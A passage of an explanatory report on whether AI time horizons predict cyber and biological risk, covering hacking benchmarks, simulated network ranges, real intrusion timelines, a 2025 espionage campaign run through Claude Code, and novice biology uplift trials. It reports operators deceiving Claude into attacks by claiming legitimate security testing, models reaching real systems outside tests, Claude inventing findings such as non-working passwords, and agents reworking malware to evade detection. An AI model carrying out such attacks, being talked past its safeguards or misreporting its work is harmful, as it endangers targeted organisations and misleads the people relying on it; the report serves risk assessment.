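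Teamwork widens the gap, because several people can put several hours of work into one hour on the clock. The recorded time can also overstate the work, because it can include hours when the whole team was still solving other challenges.

Even so, first solve times predicted quite well what early AI agents would find hard. *Cybench* (2024) collected 40 challenges from four competitions, with first solve times from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, and tested eight models on them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most attempts at challenges that the fastest team had solved within 11 minutes succeeded. Without hints, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team longer than that, and the hardest had taken 136 times as long. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the collection by June 2026.

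### Three estimates of the cyber horizon

In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five collections, ranging from terminal commands that take a second to the longest challenges in Cybench. The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software.

Peters, a software engineer who paid for the work personally, had real human times only for Cybench. Peters estimated most of the others with help from AI, using Cybench's first solve times as reference points for the other competition challenges. When a commenter objected that first solve times come from the fastest group, Peters agreed that this might explain much of the gap with METR. The agents also had only one try at each task, with at most 25 actions.

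Peters's work led to Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, which published a larger study in April 2026. It had 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped establish how long the tasks take people. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* lists the sources as Peters's five collections plus CVEBench and CyberGym, which use flaws from real software. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of roughly three hours.

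Going from six minutes to three hours takes five doublings, but the best models in the two studies came out only about eight months apart. At the rate Lyptus measured, horizons should have doubled once or twice in that time. Most of the increase must therefore come from differences between the studies in tasks, human times and limits on the agents.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the RepliBench tests, has a separate series that uses its own tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and attacks on websites, and mainly reports the 80% horizon. For example, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its 50% horizon would be a little over an hour if the usual ratio between the two holds. The table compares the latest results from each series. The token limit caps how much text the agent can process.

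| Series | Source of human times | Latest horizon | Doubling time | With a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | First solve times for 40 tasks, mostly AI-assisted estimates for the rest | 6 minutes | 5 months | Not tried |
| Lyptus, April to July 2026 | Study with ten security professionals | 5.1 hours (GPT-5.5, 2 million tokens) | 5.7 months since 2024, 9.8 since 2019 | Over 12 hours, at up to 50 million tokens |
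| AISI, May 2026 | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | Newest models at the limit of the test (80% success, 2.5 million tokens) | 4.7 months, from late 2024 to February 2026 | Too few failures to calculate a horizon |

Estimates of the doubling time agree much more closely than estimates of the horizons. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it leaves out, although its November 2025 estimate was eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI doesn't know whether their results reflect a one-time jump or the start of faster growth.

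AISI's tests have the same weakness as METR's for long tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit, so the results can't show at what length it would begin to fail.

The token limit matters as much as the choice of model. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased a time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. The 50-million-token result for GPT-5.5 comes from a later Lyptus note, which *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum* summarizes. Lyptus retried only the tasks the model had failed, so part of the gain comes from the second attempt.

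A limit of 2 million tokens is also unrealistically low. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so 2 million would cost less than $2, and a serious attacker would almost certainly spend more. AISI keeps its limit low because this makes models from different years comparable and leaves enough failures to fit a curve. The low limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but it makes the resulting horizon a poor estimate of what a model could do for an attacker.

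*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that spending more money raised success on Cybench, though by very different amounts for different models. Spending more brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive work.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Most competition challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to move between machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must take over in many connected steps. In one range, called The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

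The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

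GPT-5.5's result fits its cyber horizon reasonably well. With a large budget, its horizon on the Lyptus tasks was more than 12 hours, and on METR's typical curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon has a 38% chance of completing a 20-hour task. Ten attempts are too few to check the fit more closely.

Other evidence suggests that long attacks require abilities that single challenges don't measure. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the models that Lyptus found to have a three-hour horizon, on simulated attacks with many stages. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model did well on single tasks but completed none of these scenarios, and its performance fell when it had to coordinate a long operation or make decisions at the right moment. This weakness had shrunk a lot by September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of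 59% on the scenarios for that model, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July model.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had planted a route through The Last Ones for agents to find. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the counts at 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose successful runs had a median cost of about $168.

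This result is hard to convert into a human solve time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, and AISI spent five months building the range, but neither figure measures how long a human attacker would need. AISI also can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

The results still allow a rough lower bound on the time horizon. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. If an expert would need at least 20 hours there, as on the easier range, a 78% success rate corresponds to a horizon of about 70 hours on METR's typical curve, in the week band. This is suggestive, but one network can't establish a horizon, because it may happen to suit the model. A setup error also gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so an expert who started from the same position might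 have needed less time.

### A flaw that takes weeks to find and minutes to use

Human solve times for the same software flaw vary widely with the task. An expert might take weeks to find the flaw and days to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, but anyone who obtains the finished exploit might be able to use it in minutes. A model with a one-hour horizon might therefore be unable to find the flaw but able to attack with it once someone publishes the exploit.

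Benchmarks start at different points in this sequence. In CyberGym, for example, the model gets a description of the flaw and has to write code that triggers it. The human time for these tasks doesn't include finding the flaw, so a long time horizon on them is only weak evidence that a model can find new ones.

The search also fits the time scale poorly, because people can split up the code and check it in parallel. Under METR's definition, weeks of searching might be many short tasks. Epoch AI's review supports this reading. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that AI models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks, which doesn't require a one-year horizon. According to AISLE, a startup, a few small open models can spot flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

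Writing exploits seems to depend more on the model than finding flaws does. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less sure how much the model had improved at finding flaws, because companies had also begun spending far more to look for them. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A cyber horizon is therefore a better guide to how well a model can exploit a flaw than to how many new flaws it will find.

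### A challenge that depends on one idea

Some challenges require little work once the solver has the right idea. One Cybench challenge has a first solve time of about 7.5 hours, but its intended solution mostly applies a published mathematical result. Someone who already knew the result could presumably finish much sooner.

First solve times are especially misleading when a challenge depends on having an idea. If the idea is equally likely to occur to a team in any hour, the first of 100 equally good teams will have it in one-hundredth of the average time, so a challenge that takes 50 hours on average would have a first solve time of about 30 minutes. If a challenge instead takes 50 hours of steady work, with the same steps for every team, the fastest team would probably still need many hours. First solve times would put these two challenges in different bands, even though they take a typical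 team equally long.

An AI may need none of that time if the answer was in its training data. Peters thinks the training data almost certainly included answers to many tasks in the 2025 study, and several times caught models searching the web for published solutions. Knowing the solution saves the most time on challenges where the only obstacle is finding the right idea.

Letting a model work longer may not help much if it lacks the idea for an attack. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) raised Claude Mythos 5's time limit for breaking encryption schemes from two hours to sixteen. The model's successes in the first tier rose from 42 to 47 of 49, and it broke nine more schemes at full strength. But most of those nine breaks exploited mistakes in the code implementing the scheme. The researchers concluded that the model used the extra time to build and run attacks and gained no new ability to analyze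 the encryption itself.

Challenges of this kind may be one reason that difficulty for humans now predicts AI success less reliably than it did in 2024. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared four models on Cybench and found that some did better on challenges with "hard" solve times than on those with "medium" ones. On Irregular's tests with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. It solved none in the top tier, so difficulty still matters at the extremes.

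### What a day or a week of hacking skill means for harm

A cyber horizon of a day, measured with a realistic budget, is good evidence that a model can break into a small, poorly defended network without an expert's help. The Last Ones tests this directly. Such a model also lets people with little skill do what used to take training. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking challenges that most novices failed in 2025, even with eight hours and a chatbot's help. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of these challenges using AI agents.

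A horizon of a week would suggest that the model can also find its own way through a better protected network, as both Astra models did in Zero Energy. It would not show that the model can avoid detection, because Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team watching and responding, and agents in the earlier ranges faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Real intruders often have to stay hidden for days or weeks after they break in, and time horizons don't measure whether a model can do that.

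A short time horizon offers only weak reassurance, because many attacks need little skill. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), whose work for Anthropic examined real misuse of AI, also question in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* whether an attacker's technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk.

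So far, harm has not risen in step with time horizons. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November 2026 of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents over the coming months, but that experts had not yet seen an increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws, which tests of attacking skill do not measure. Attackers may also be slow to adopt new tools.

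A model reaches OpenAI's highest cyber risk level, also called Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI has placed GPT-6.2 Astra at this level, and AISI says the Zero Energy results support that rating. The level isn't defined in hours, but for cyberattacks its definition is a better basis for a rule than a horizon alone, because it specifies how well the target is protected. A rule that uses a horizon should at least fix the token budget, since a developer could otherwise lower the measured horizon by giving the model fewer tokens.

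It also matters who can get the model. AISI disabled the safeguards on the models it tested in Zero Energy. Most users can't do that with a closed model, but anyone can with an open-weight one. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skill. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has stayed about the same. If the gap holds, criminals will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills by the middle of 2027.

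## How long real intrusions last

Some intruders stay inside a network for months, but security companies measure intrusions in calendar time, and the intruder may be doing nothing for much of that time. "An extended cyber campaign" may therefore be a poor risk milestone for the week or month band. In 2025, a spying campaign run mostly through an AI attacked about 30 organizations while models were still in the hour band, with people making the few decisions that connected one stage to the next.

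### Dwell time and breakout time

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is in a network before being detected. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google business that investigates breaches. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans worked for companies as IT staff under false identities. Intruders using malware called BRICKSTORM went undetected for nearly 400 days.

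CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, defines breakout time as how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. It reports that breakout time for criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes of entry.

Both companies sell protection against intruders, and each sees only its own cases. Dwell time also leaves out intrusions that nobody has noticed yet. The mix of cases can move the median even if intruders in general behave as before. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days to a subset of intruders who stay hidden longer, often in equipment such as routers that security software doesn't monitor well. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), CrowdStrike's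 August threat-hunting report included automated attacks for the first time, whereas earlier editions covered only intrusions with a person at the keyboard. Differences between the company's newer and older figures may therefore reflect what it counts rather than a change in the attacks.

Neither measure shows how much skilled work an intrusion took. Dwell time ends when the defender notices, so it depends heavily on how closely the defender is looking. A company that deletes its logs after the standard 90 days may have no record of how an intruder got in 400 days earlier. Breakout time can understate the work because it starts after the attackers have prepared their tools, and an expert starting from nothing could need far longer than 29 minutes.

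Criminal groups also often divide the work, with one breaking in and then passing its access to another, which steals data or demands a ransom. According to Kutscher, the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Even a long attack may be a series of shorter tasks in METR's sense if several specialists carry it out in turn.

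### From calendar days to working hours

Unlike a time horizon, the calendar length of an intrusion includes nights, time spent waiting for the victim to do something useful, and deliberate inactivity to avoid notice. It also doesn't reflect how many people may have been working at once.

These figures from Mandiant and CrowdStrike don't include attackers' working hours, so converting elapsed time to working hours requires assumptions. A three-week intrusion, for example, spans 504 hours of elapsed time and 15 weekdays. The inputs below are guesses, chosen to cover a plausible range.

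| | Quiet intruder | Middle case | Busy team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays with any activity | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Hours per person on an active day | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total working hours | 6 | 48 | 360 |
| Hours per person | 6 | 24 | 120 |

If each person's work depended on everyone else's, the total hours are the better guide to the necessary horizon, because one expert would have to do all the work as a single task. If the team worked on separate problems, the hours per person are the better guide. Depending on these choices, the same three weeks could belong in any of the four bands. The middle case is plausible, since AISI estimated that an expert would need 20 hours to take over the easier of its simulated networks. All three columns leave out preparation before the break-in, which could add weeks.

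Even an intruder who does little work may need a long horizon if every action risks discovery, much like a replicating AI that has to survive. If, as in that example, an agent does one hour-long job a day and any failure ends the attempt, it would need a horizon of about 176 hours on METR's typical curve, just inside the month band, to have an even chance of lasting 122 days, the median for espionage. If it acted once a week, about 25 hours would be enough. Both figures would be lower in a network where failures often go unnoticed. The case for the month band is therefore strongest for an agent that must stay active for months in a closely watched network without help.

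### Three campaigns compared

The 2025 AI campaign is the only one of the three cases here with published timings for an AI's work. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state and confirms a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets.

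The operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Claude then surveyed the networks, looked for weaknesses and prepared attacks. People approved the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to get further into the networks, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

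In one sequence, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, while the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. At these two stages, people worked about 3% to 6% as long as Claude did.

Claude's hours are running time, while time horizons are measured in human working time. If Claude was three times as fast as an expert, a four-hour run would correspond to 12 hours on the time horizon scale. Nobody has published the actual ratio for this campaign. Anthropic doesn't give the campaign's total length either, and the ten days in its report are how long its own investigation took.

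How long an intrusion lasts can be a misleading measure of how much work it took. In February 2024, U.S. agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Five years of full-time work would be about 10,000 hours, sixty times the lower end of the month band. But the agencies believed the group wanted to be able to disrupt these systems in a future crisis, and an intruder with that aim can leave a network alone for long periods. People also began these intrusions years before AI agents could have run them, so the intrusions provide little evidence of what horizon an AI would need.

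Hackers spent months preparing the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, then finished it very quickly. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars) gives the company's timeline. In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance found the problem and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team. In September, an engineer looking for a new job interviewed with a fake company, met its supposed chief executive by video, and downloaded malicious code.

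On October 20, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. They waited nine days, then emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes on October 29. They went on to take other cryptocurrencies, and the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. The next day, Binance's *Security Incident Update* estimated the total impact at around $6.3 billion. The company later said about $2.85 billion of this was frozen. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

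The dwell time was between one and two months, counting from the September break-in. The whole campaign took four to five months, but the known steps account for only a small part of that time. Much of the rest may have been spent waiting or working on other victims.

| Campaign | Calendar time | Main stages | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude, 2025 | Work sessions over several days, total length unpublished | 1 to 4 hours of AI running time to find and exploit a flaw, 2 to 6 hours to extract a database | Chose targets and approved the main steps, 10% to 20% of the effort |
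| Volt Typhoon | At least five years in some networks | Entry, then years of keeping access | Ran the intrusions |
| Binance, 2026 | Four to five months | Two break-ins about three months apart, nine days of control before the theft, under four hours of transfers | Posed as an employer in interviews |

In the Binance case, the interview was the stage that most clearly needed people. METR's task suite has no similar task, so even a month-long horizon in software wouldn't show that an AI could hold a convincing video interview. But companies can't count on attackers always needing people for this stage. CrowdStrike reports that another North Korean group has used AI-generated personas to place more of its people inside companies.

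### How people make up for a short horizon

When Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign, no measured model had a time horizon as long as a workday. GPT-5, released a month earlier, had a horizon of about 3.5 hours on METR's newer task suite. On METR's typical curve, a model with that horizon has about an 8% chance of completing a 40-hour task alone.

Splitting the campaign into pieces that a person checks makes success more likely, as it does for other long tasks. If each piece would take an expert four hours, the model has a 47% chance of completing it, and it needs to be reliable only until the next review. Someone also has to keep track of the whole operation, but software can do much of this. In the 2025 campaign, a program around Claude recorded what Claude had found, so work could resume days later without anyone explaining the situation again.

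The reviewer doesn't have to know how to do the work. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* reports that, according to Jacob Klein of Anthropic, operators mostly gave commands like "Yes, continue" and asked "Are you sure about that?" The question was worth asking because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but a person can often catch a false password in minutes by testing it.

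Attackers who would accept any of many targets can also tolerate a higher failure rate than those who want a particular company. An agent with an 8% chance of breaking into each of 30 separate targets would be expected to break into two or three. This is only an illustration, because hacking horizons in 2025 were probably much shorter than 3.5 hours.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that how well users orchestrated the AI, rather than their technical skill, now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones.

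### What changes when fewer people are involved

When people make the decisions in an attack campaign, it can grow only as fast as they can work. If they supply 10% to 20% of the effort, the same team can run five to ten times as many attacks as it could by doing all the work itself. Without people, the remaining limits would be the cost of computing, the number of vulnerable targets and the defenders' response.

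Anthropic's later cases suggest that AI can greatly change the scale of intrusions even while people are still involved. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One attacker targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating a method that had worked and adjusting it for each target. A single French-speaking hacktivist tracked 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

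None of these hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Publicly available software now provides much of the structure that the 2025 group had to build. In some operations, agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with minimal supervision. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

Attackers are also automating part of the work of staying hidden. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage had agents monitor whether security products recognized its tools, and rework the tools when they did. Defenders used to gain time by detecting a tool, because the attackers then had to build another. If agents can rework tools reliably, an intruder might stay hidden for longer without more human work, though Anthropic describes the full effect on defenders as holding "at least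 in theory".

More autonomy doesn't necessarily make each attack worse. Anthropic says people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in its report. It expects autonomy mainly to make attacks cheaper, which would make more victims worth attacking. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, because most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organizational failures. That judgment predates most of the newer cases. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and sees only attackers who use Claude, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

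A useful legal milestone for the week band would state how much expert work an agent completes between human decisions, how many targets one person can handle with it, and whether a security team is actively looking for it. "Able to take part in an extended cyber campaign" would be a poor milestone for this band, because models met it in the hour band. "Able to run one without people" fits better, going by the middle case above, but all of these campaigns involved people to some extent. Running time alone would not be enough either. The Russian-linked group also had scheduled jobs that renewed its stolen access without human involvement, and a simple program with almost no time horizon can do that for months.

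## Biological weapons and other physical-world hazards

In the 2025 espionage campaign, people made a few decisions and an AI did most of the work. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would more likely do the work by hand and use an AI as an adviser. In that case, the length of the software tasks the AI can finish alone is a poor guide to the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, when the best models had time horizons of only a few hours.

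### The parts of a biological hazard

Causing harm with biology requires knowledge, a plan, laboratory skill, materials and time for slow steps to finish. A time horizon measured on software tasks could measure some of the planning, but very little of the rest.

Knowledge mostly comes in short pieces. The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to fix problems that come up in virus experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question on tests of this kind and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that virologists got only 22.1% right on the Virology Capabilities Test in their own areas of expertise. METR uses task length as a stand-in for difficulty, but this fails for short, very hard questions. METR also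 times only the people who succeed, so it would count such a question as at most half an hour of work, even if nearly four in five experts got it wrong.

Planning experiments is closer to what METR measures, because it is desk work and a mistake in one part of a plan can ruin the rest. But a time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't carry over to other fields, so measuring one for planning experiments would require a separate set of tasks and timing experts on them.

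Laboratory skill includes handling tiny volumes accurately, avoiding contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Biologists call know-how that comes only from practice "tacit knowledge". Success at writing code is very indirect evidence about these skills.

Getting materials depends on money, suppliers and access to a laboratory. An agent could handle some of the correspondence, but a supplier can still refuse to sell. Waiting for cells to grow lengthens a project but adds hardly any work, and they grow at the same speed whoever looks after them. A project that takes two calendar months may involve only a few weeks of work, or less.

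Improving one part of a project may not raise the danger in proportion, because failure at another part can still stop it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough idea of how much the other parts matter. Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory.

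### Biology safeguards at short horizons

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the clearest evidence that a given time horizon does not mark the same level of danger for every risk. METR measured its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and argued that even 20 hours would be too little to automate AI research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the model was below the High level for AI self-improvement, but OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025 (*ChatGPT agent System Card*). That model belonged to the same family as o3, whose horizon is about two hours.

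The two ratings differ because OpenAI defines them differently. A High rating in self-improvement requires a model to be as useful as a very capable research engineer. A High rating in biology depends on how much a model helps a person with limited training create a known threat. A model can give that help in short answers while the person does the long task.

Anthropic acted even earlier, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, which brought stronger safeguards against biological misuse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to a trial in which the model gave novices notable help with acquiring a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an improvement of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The leading models released before and after Opus 4, o3 and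 GPT-5, had horizons of about 2 and 3.5 hours. Opus 4's horizon was therefore far below any that METR or the forecasters have linked to automated research.

These decisions don't prove that either model could have helped someone make a weapon. OpenAI chose to apply the safeguards to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on mixed evidence. On OpenAI's tests, the model beat the median expert at virology questions and scored 77% on questions about tacit knowledge, just below a consensus of experts at 80%. But it did worse than the median scientist, who scored 42%, at finding errors in published laboratory protocols.

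A model's ability in biology doesn't have to rise with its ability in software. A single scale that put biology at one or two hours and the other dangers higher would have worked tolerably well for the models of 2025, but a developer could train a model heavily on biology and little on software, or leave much of the biology out of a coding model's training data. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes a model built for coding that scored roughly level with human experts on two tests of virology and dangerous pathogens. Other open models did at least as well, so a model can evidently reach that level in biology without being exceptional.

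OpenAI's ratings a year later also fit poorly with a single scale. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the ratings for the newer model in the table.

| OpenAI model | Time horizon | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | No published reading (GPT-6 Astra: about 40 hours) | High | Critical | High |

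While horizons grew about fifteenfold, the ratings for cybersecurity and self-improvement rose and the biology rating stayed at High. High is a broad category, so GPT-6.2 Astra could still be much more helpful to a would-be attacker than its predecessor was. Mowshowitz doubts that it has reached Critical in biology but is not confident. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two pandemic experts who tested a version without safeguards and found that it showed "weakness" in thinking up new biological threats. Nobody would have expected this weakness from its predecessor's horizon of around a work week.

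### Tests at a computer

On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3, the best model of early 2025, scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' score. It beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In December 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) put the new model's score at about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped develop the test, excludes questions the model refused, so the score measures what the model knows rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

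On SecureBio's main virology test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and it scored lower than earlier models on two of SecureBio's other tests. SecureBio describes the changes as mixed, with no distinct jump in biological ability. A large increase in time horizon can therefore come with a small change in the virology score. The slower rise doesn't necessarily mean that biological ability has stopped improving, because a score out of 100 has less room to grow than a horizon does.

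A high score shows that a model can answer an expert's questions, but a novice may not know what to ask. Studies of "uplift" therefore measure how much better people do with AI than without it. Early studies found little uplift. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild improvement in planning a biological threat, too small to be statistically significant. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

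More recent results for work at a computer are much stronger. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biosecurity-related biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

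The AIs often did better alone than the novices did with their help. The novices asked poor questions or failed to use good answers. An AI that needs a person to ask the right question may therefore be less dangerous in a novice's hands than its own score suggests.

In late 2025, the AI Security Institute reported a similar effect for written plans. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as those using the internet alone, and that the institute tested feasibility in a laboratory. Someone would still have to carry out the protocol.

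### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence about carrying out the laboratory work comes from an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models. The models ran without the filters that companies normally use to block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

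Participants worked on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks, which 4 of 77 did in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 did in the internet group (6.6%).

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight harm and a substantial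 benefit.

The trial shows that the length of a dangerous project is only loosely related to the length of the tasks the AI completes. It ran for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, close to a working month. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, about one every ten minutes. If the AI had given good enough advice, a person might have finished a project near the month band with a model that never did more than a few minutes of work at a time.

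Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and treated the tasks separately instead of as one project, so even the successful participants had not shown that they could do the whole job.

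### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The result could mean that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier, or that the AI of mid-2025 gave poor advice. Participants became less convinced over time that AI was helping, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Seeing someone do a task may teach hand skills better than reading about it. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that wrong advice was a large part of the problem.

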